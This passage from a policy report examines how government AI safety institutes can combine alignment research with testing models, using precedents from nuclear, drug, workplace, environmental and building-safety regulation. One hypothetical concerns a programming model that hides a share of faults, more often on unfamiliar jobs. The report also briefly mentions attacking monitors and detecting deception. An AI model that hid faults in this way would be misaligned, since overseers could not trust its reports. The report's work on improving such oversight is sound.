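The UK institute has no statutory basis, and Burnham moved it to a new department without needing a vote. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give it statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, and made no commitment. By October 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, had promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

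The American bill that Roll Call covered would give the US center a basis in law, so a president could no longer abolish it alone, which was a danger in January 2025. The bill would have done much less to prevent the events of 2026, because a center established by law can still lack a permanent director and stop publishing. A stronger law could require the center to publish its findings by a fixed date each year, with exceptions for dangerous details. It could also require the government to explain to Congress why the director's post was empty.

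Narayan's own speech includes an example of the limits of legislation. Early in the Industrial Revolution, Parliament passed laws to protect children who worked in factories, but the laws achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which at first had four inspectors for thousands of mills. A legal basis for alignment research would be equally weak without enough researchers to do it.

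Legislation may also come too late. If a British bill took a year to pass and its measures another year to start, it would come into force at the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI systems will have replaced the best human researchers by then. That forecast may be wrong, so legislation is still worth pursuing, but the likely delay is a reason not to wait for it.

### Longer budgets and more distance from ministers

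A multi-year budget would be quicker to arrange. Using a crude estimate of £660,000 in total spending per technical employee, a team of eight alignment researchers would cost about £5.3 million a year, or £26 million over five years. That is less than a quarter of the £120 million announced in October. If the government reserved that money for alignment research now, the institute could offer longer contracts and tell universities which subjects it would still be funding in 2030.

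A later chancellor could cancel the reservation, but would have to do so openly. At present, alignment research can shrink without any announcement, because managers can leave posts empty or move people to urgent tests. A published minimum would at least let MPs see when this happened. The institute would also need permission to change the programme's subjects, or it might have to spend money on a method that no longer looked promising.

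Arm's-length status would put more distance between researchers and ministers. Britain's nearest example is ARIA, the research agency that runs Safeguarded AI. Parliament created it through a 2022 act that bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years. An alignment programme there is safer from sudden reorganisation than one at the institute, although ARIA's own managers can still end it.

In July 2026 the government moved the UK institute in the other direction, closer to the Prime Minister. This has advantages for an adviser. Burnham, for instance, read the institute's November warning to MPs within a day of receiving it. The closeness could be a disadvantage if a prime minister wanted to hide bad news, which critics fear about the American center's new reporting arrangement. So far there is no public sign of this in Britain.

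Advice and urgent testing gain a lot from being near the centre of government, but long-term alignment research gains much less. A government could therefore keep a small team of alignment researchers at its institute to help ministers judge companies' claims. It could pay for the longer programmes through a body like ARIA. Researchers could move between the two for a year at a time to keep the institute's team up to date with new work.

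Some protections require little money or effort. An institute can make sure at least two people understand each project, and ask researchers to write down failed approaches as well as successful ones. The UK alignment team did something similar when it published its open problems, which outsiders can still work on now that several of the people who wrote them have left. The institute can also stagger its grants so they don't all end in the same year.

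An endowment would offer an outside body the most independence, because a government cannot easily take back money it has already given. It would also be expensive. A fund that spends 4 per cent of its value each year would need £250 million to support £10 million of research annually, which is more than twice what the Treasury gave the institute in October. The trustees might keep funding the same approach long after the field had moved on.

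Forecasts that AI systems will soon take over the research are a strong reason not to set up a permanent endowment, since most of its money would still be unspent when they did. A fund designed to run out would be more sensible. A government could pay in £50 million at the start, enough to support the same £10 million a year for five years, and let the trustees spend it faster if AI advanced quickly. A new government could decline to renew the fund, but could not stop the work already under way.

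## Does research compromise a neutral tester? Evidence from other industries

Secure funding would protect an institute's alignment researchers, but it would also make any conflict of interest harder to remove. Researchers who help design a fix may later judge it too leniently, because a bad result would reflect badly on them. They may trust safety cases that use their own methods more than equally good ones that don't. They may also come to depend on companies for models and data, and soften their criticism to keep that access.

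Research can compromise a tester without anyone being dishonest. Suppose an institute's alignment team invents a training method that makes programming models report faults, and a company adopts it. The company's model hides 1 per cent of faults on jobs like those the team used to develop the method, and 8 per cent on unfamiliar jobs. The institute's testers borrow most of their jobs from the alignment team because they are ready to use. If 90 per cent of the test jobs are familiar, the testers will report that the model hides 1.7 per cent of faults, compared with 4.5 per cent if the test were split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar jobs.

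Nobody has publicly shown an AI institute making this mistake, but the oldest institutes are only three years old. Other industries have had to combine safety research with official judgement for much longer.

### Nuclear regulators with their own researchers

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to regulate nuclear power and to encourage its use, according to *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2010), published by the present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In the early 1970s, articles in the journal *Science* alleged that the AEC's reactor development division had taken money from safety research on ordinary reactors to speed up work on a new type, the breeder reactor. They also alleged that the division had forbidden its safety researchers to talk directly to the AEC's regulatory staff.

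Congress broke up the commission with the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, which separated licensing from the commission's other functions. Reactor development went to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and the NRC took over regulation in January 1975.

Congress still let the regulator do research, and created an office inside the NRC for the studies needed for licensing and related work. Under *42 USC 5845*, the office's director may report directly to the commissioners, so a finding that embarrasses the licensing staff doesn't have to go through that staff first.

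The 1974 law roughly separated research that checks industry's claims from research that develops industry's products. If a company calculates that its emergency cooling system will stop the fuel from melting, NRC researchers can check this with their own computer model. The Department of Energy can pay for a new reactor design, which the NRC may later have to judge.

Congress blurred this line in 1977, when it told the NRC to write a long-term plan for developing "new or improved safety systems" for nuclear plants, a provision still in the U.S. Code (2016). If the NRC helped develop a cooling system, it might later have to decide whether that system was good enough. Congress apparently accepted this risk for safety equipment.

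The research office still exists. In April 2026, NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* described plans to keep it outside the agency's new business lines, put it in charge of technical training, and prioritize research that helps with licensing and oversight. The NRC also wants to use related work by the Department of Energy's laboratories. This could save money, but the NRC would get more of its evidence from the department that develops reactors.

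Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because it both regulated and promoted the nuclear industry. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the US center, which tests American models and also encourages other countries to adopt them. The UK institute's alignment research creates a smaller conflict, closer to the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would face if it helped improve a safety system.

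France recently merged two nuclear bodies, whereas the US split one in 1974, though the French merger combined regulation with expertise, not with promotion. France used to have a nuclear regulator, ASN, and a separate institute, IRSN, which did research and gave the regulator expert opinions. On 1 January 2025 the two became a single independent authority, ASNR (2025). About 1,600 people from the institute were due to join 500 from the regulator, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

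The French government wanted to merge the two nuclear safety organisations to pool technical skills and speed up reviews as France built more reactors. It also argued that a single body would make safety control more independent, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Staff unions warned that the merger would destabilise both organisations just as their workload was growing, Batinfo reported.

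The CGT, one of those unions, also objected on principle. Its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* argues that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. When experts work for a separate body and publish their advice, outsiders can see when the regulator rejects it. Inside one organisation, a manager can settle the disagreement in a meeting without anyone else learning of it.

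By its first annual report, ASNR had recruited a scientific director and set rules for publishing expert opinions. Those rules will protect the experts better if ASNR publishes their opinions in full, whatever decision it reaches. It is too early to say whether the merger has affected the quality or independence of its work.

Neither the United States nor France took research away from its nuclear regulator. The French objectors wanted to keep expert assessment separate from the final decision. Most AI institutes already have that separation because they make no binding decisions.

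### When the same people do research and review products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines the two jobs more closely. Some of its scientists, mainly in the centre that regulates vaccines, blood products and gene therapies, do laboratory research and also review companies' applications. The same person might spend part of the week studying how to measure a vaccine's strength and the rest assessing a company's vaccine.

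Doing research can improve an agency's tests. In 2008, patients died after receiving contaminated heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the standard tests had not detected the contaminant. FDA scientists and outside researchers had to do original research to identify it, and the agency published new tests that could find it.

In the best-known review of the agency's science, *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007), a panel of the FDA's Science Board reported that the agency's scientific base had eroded and that it could not keep up with new science. The panel examined whether the agency had enough expertise, so its report is weak evidence on whether scientists are too lenient toward products close to their own research. To limit financial conflicts, the FDA restricts its employees' investments in the companies it regulates. An AI institute that recruits from developers would need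 a similar rule, since its recruits may still own shares in their former employers.

### Workplace safety, where the researchers enforce nothing

Of the five arrangements, American workplace safety separates research from regulation most clearly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes and enforces the rules. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) does research and recommends ways to prevent injuries and illness but has no regulatory powers, as NRDC's *Attacks on the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health* explains. The two agencies belong to different government departments.

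Employers have less reason to fear researchers who cannot fine them. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Team Derailed Corporate America’s Most Valuable Consultant* reports that many businesses opposed the Trump administration's attempt to cut NIOSH in 2025, and cites a RAND estimate that the institute's work was worth billions of dollars a year to the country.

NIOSH researches workplace hazards and also tests and certifies N95 masks, which filter fine particles from the air. Manufacturers design the masks, so NIOSH is mostly checking their claims. An AI institute that studied how deception works and then tested companies' models for it would be in a similar position.

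NIOSH's separation from the regulator, OSHA, did not protect it from politicians. On 1 April 2025 its parent department sent layoff notices to 90 per cent of NIOSH's roughly 1,000 employees (AIHA's *HHS Reverses NIOSH Staffing Cuts*, 2026). Occupational Health & Safety (2025) reported that NIOSH's headcount was down to about 550 by that July. The cuts also threatened OSHA's work, even though OSHA is in another department, because its rules and enforcement depend heavily on evidence from NIOSH.

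A federal judge soon restored some of the work, ordering the government on 14 May 2025 to bring back staff and continue health surveillance programmes for miners under the mine safety law, according to ASSP's *NIOSH Reinstatements a Critical Step Forward for Worker Safety*. The law protected these programmes better than a general promise to support research could have. A government that wants to protect alignment research could likewise name particular duties in law, such as investigating the causes of serious incidents.

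The administration withdrew all the layoff notices in January 2026. But employees who had retired, accepted a payment to leave or found other jobs did not automatically return (AIHA, 2026). Congress restored NIOSH's 2026 budget to $366.8 million, and the administration then proposed $92.2 million for 2027, about a quarter as much (Johnson, 2026, *NIOSH Core Functions Face Elimination in FY27 Funding Proposal*).

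NIOSH has continued to publish findings that are awkward for an administration that supports coal. In August 2026 it reported that 32 per cent of veteran underground coal miners in Central Appalachia had black lung disease, more than 60 per cent above the rate in its 2018 report (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, *Who Pays the Price?*, 2026). In November it was asking the public how to keep workers safe around humanoid robots. Its budget is still at risk, but Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026) expects Democrats to control both houses of Congress from January and to examine worker protection budgets more closely.

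### Bringing researchers closer to decisions at the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both regulates pollution and studies it. For half a century, a single office did most of its research and was "largely shielded" from the policy offices run by political appointees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Risks Integrity of EPA Science by Removing Research Office* (2025).

Critics thought the office's research was too isolated from the agency's needs. The House Science Committee's *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026) cites reports by government auditors and the National Academy of Sciences on this problem, among others. An AI institute's alignment team could become isolated in the same way if it spent years on theory while the institute's testers struggled with problems it could have helped solve.

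In July 2025 the EPA closed its research office, which had employed more than 1,500 people the year before. It moved some researchers into the offices that write regulations and others into a new unit under the agency's head, and laid off others. The new structure took effect that October, according to E&E News' *EPA finalizes reorganization of research office*. Republicans on the House science committee argued that scientists and regulators would now talk earlier and duplicate less work.

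The change also gave political appointees more influence over research. At a hearing in June 2026, a Democrat quoted an internal memo requiring the new unit's scientific activities to be "supported by appropriate political leadership". Maureen Gwinn, the agency's top science official, said she had written the memo to make sure research matched the administration's priorities (Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, 2026). She also said there had been some delays to research related to executive orders.

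The agency's scientists had published 61 peer-reviewed papers in 2026 by early May, compared with 339 in all of 2024, according to a non-profit's count that Nextgov cites. At that pace they would publish about 180 this year, a little over half the 2024 total. Papers often appear long after the research, and the count is better evidence of lost output than of bias in the remaining work. When the committee's chair asked Gwinn whether science at the agency had improved or declined, she said it was too early to give a yes or no answer.

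The EPA and the NRC are both regulators that do their own research, but the NRC has kept its researchers together in one office. Contact with regulators can make research more useful, but politicians who have to approve research can stop unwelcome projects before they start. An AI institute would face this risk of political interference even if it only tested models, as critics of the US center's reporting to a White House office have pointed out.

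### A laboratory that needed its customers

Britain's Building Research Establishment (BRE) began as a government laboratory that studied fire and other hazards in buildings. The government privatised it in 1997, and it continued to test products for the companies that made them.

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread through the outer cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. Luke Bisby, a professor of fire and structures and expert witness to the public inquiry, named the privatisation as one of the clear factors behind the official failures that preceded the fire, according to The Construction Index's *Bisby report sets out Grenfell regulatory failings* (2022).

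In its 2024 final report, the inquiry criticised BRE's fire tests on external walls for inadequate practices, poor reporting and a lack of scientific rigour. It found that manufacturers could manipulate the laboratory, and that the laboratory had in some cases put keeping its customers ahead of rigour and public safety. In one 2014 test, the insulation company Celotex added fire-resistant boards to the wall, and the test report did not mention them.

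Suppose a manufacturer orders 20 tests a year at £50,000 each. A laboratory that fails one product risks losing £1 million a year if the manufacturer moves to a less demanding laboratory. This pressure exists whether or not the laboratory does any research. Payment cannot fully explain the poor work at BRE, however, because the inquiry traced it back to 1991, when the government still owned BRE.

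The government also lost expertise when it sold the laboratory. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator, which would involve state certification. BRE might once have been equipped for that work, according to The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings*. A government that moved all its alignment researchers out of its institute could come to regret it for the same reason.

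### When does research create a conflict?

In these cases, the most serious conflicts came from promoting an industry or earning money from its products. Research that checked a product generally improved the judgement of the people who did it. There is less evidence about research that develops remedies, because the NRC and the FDA mostly leave product development to others.

An institute is checking when it attacks a company's monitor and developing when it designs a monitor for the company. The conflict of interest begins when the institute has to judge a product that contains its own work. A proof about debate creates hardly any conflict while no company relies on debate. If a developer later based its safety case on that proof, the people who wrote the proof should not approve the case, although they should still explain the proof to whoever does.

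The UK institute has already come close to this situation. It simulated monitors before companies had them, and later tested the companies' real ones. The earlier work probably helped it find weaknesses in those monitors. But an institute that recommended one monitor to every company would have more at stake when testing it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The NRC can refuse a licence and the FDA can keep a drug off the market. Most AI institutes cannot block a model's release, so a biased test result does not by itself put a dangerous model on sale. Companies may still cite a favourable result to reassure customers or ministers, who may treat it as official approval. The EU's AI Office is closer to the NRC and FDA because it can restrict a model's sale.

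A nuclear plant operator has to cooperate with its regulator even if it dislikes the regulator, but most AI institutes depend on companies' goodwill even to test models. Alignment research adds to this dependence only when it requires more from a company than testing does, such as training records.

AI alignment is also a much younger science than civil engineering. Civil engineers can check a bridge with methods that none of them invented, but the few people who understand a new alignment method well enough to judge it often helped develop it. If three of an institute's eight alignment researchers worked on a method, the other five can review it, but if all eight did, a strict rule against self-review would leave nobody in the institute to review it.

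AI also has very few leading developers. OSHA can have a dispute with one employer and still inspect thousands of others, but an institute that has a dispute with one AI company could lose access to a large share of the most important models.

### Safeguards an institute could adopt

Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for private auditors of AI companies, such as disclosing financial relationships and requiring waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. The table combines these with practices from older agencies.

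| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Precedent or proposal | Difficulty for an AI institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads for testing and research | Pressure on testers to approve colleagues' methods | The NRC's research director may report directly to its commissioners | A small institute may have too few staff |
| Outside review | Favouring the institute's own methods | The EPA's Science Advisory Board | Many experts work for developers |
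| Rules for publishing expert opinions | Softened or buried findings | ASNR's first-year rules | Some details are dangerous or confidential |
| Limits on investments | Personal gain from a good result | The FDA's rules for employees | Shares in private companies are hard to sell |
| Waiting periods between jobs | Kindness to past or future employers | Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Recruits become even scarcer |

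The EPA's Science Advisory Board is a useful model for outside review because the law specifies when it gets to review the agency's proposals. When the agency's head sends out a proposed regulation under its main laws, he or she must also send the board the proposal and the scientific information behind it. The board, most of whose 37 members come from universities, can then comment. An AI institute could likewise send outside reviewers its evidence whenever it endorsed an alignment method, instead of choosing when to ask for advice.

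Separate teams would not be enough in the example of the programming model, because testers with their own manager could still have borrowed the alignment team's jobs. The testers would also need to write or commission new jobs and decide in advance what rate of hidden faults counts as a failure. If they set a limit of 2 per cent before the test, nobody could later call 4.5 per cent encouraging just because a colleague had invented the method.

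Another institute could repeat the most important tests. This would suit members of the international network, who already work on common evaluation methods, but the developer would have to give both institutes access to its model. Testers can also work without knowing which method each developer used, although a model's behaviour may reveal it.

Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors before an audit comes out, but not to influence its conclusions. An institute could publish a company's corrections next to its own report. Readers could then see whether the company had fixed a wrong number or had tried to make a bad result sound better.

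These safeguards would be a fairly small burden for a large institute. The UK institute, for example, could easily give testing and alignment research separate managers. An institute with a dozen technical staff would find this much harder. It might do better to leave developing new methods to universities and do only research that helps with checking.

### An independent clearinghouse

A larger reform would change who chooses and pays the testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposed a federal body to oversee private AI auditors. The body would accredit auditors, assign them to companies, and fund the system through voluntary fees from companies.

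The federation argues that AI safety claims now rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by outside testers they have chosen. That claim overlooks government institutes, but companies decide whether to cooperate with those too. The federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It therefore wants private auditors to do the testing and the government to oversee them.

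The proposal addresses the pressure that BRE faced. Because the clearinghouse would assign the work, a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and an auditor that failed the company's model would not lose its next job to a more lenient rival.

Companies that expect a bad result can stay out of an opt-in scheme. Customers, insurers or government buyers could push them to join by requiring an audit from the clearinghouse. Compulsory fees would work better but would need a stronger law. Since 1992, the FDA has charged drug companies a fee to review their applications, which they owe whether or not the agency approves the drug. A clearinghouse for AI would have far fewer companies to charge, so losing one could leave a serious gap in its budget.

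The clearinghouse would also shift some conflicts of interest to auditors instead of removing them. Apollo Research and Goodfire both do research and assess models. If an auditor invented a method for detecting deception and a company adopted it, the auditor would have the same reason to judge the method favorably as a government institute that had invented it. The clearinghouse would need to check for this kind of interest as well as financial ones.

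The main attraction for a government institute is that it would no longer be the only official judge of a model. Its researchers could develop and publish an alignment method and help companies use it, and the clearinghouse could then assign the audit to someone else. The institute would still have to stay out of choosing the auditor, and it could not help write accreditation rules that required its own method. A US clearinghouse would have no duty to share its confidential findings with the UK institute, so Britain would have to build a similar system or persuade American companies to accept one.
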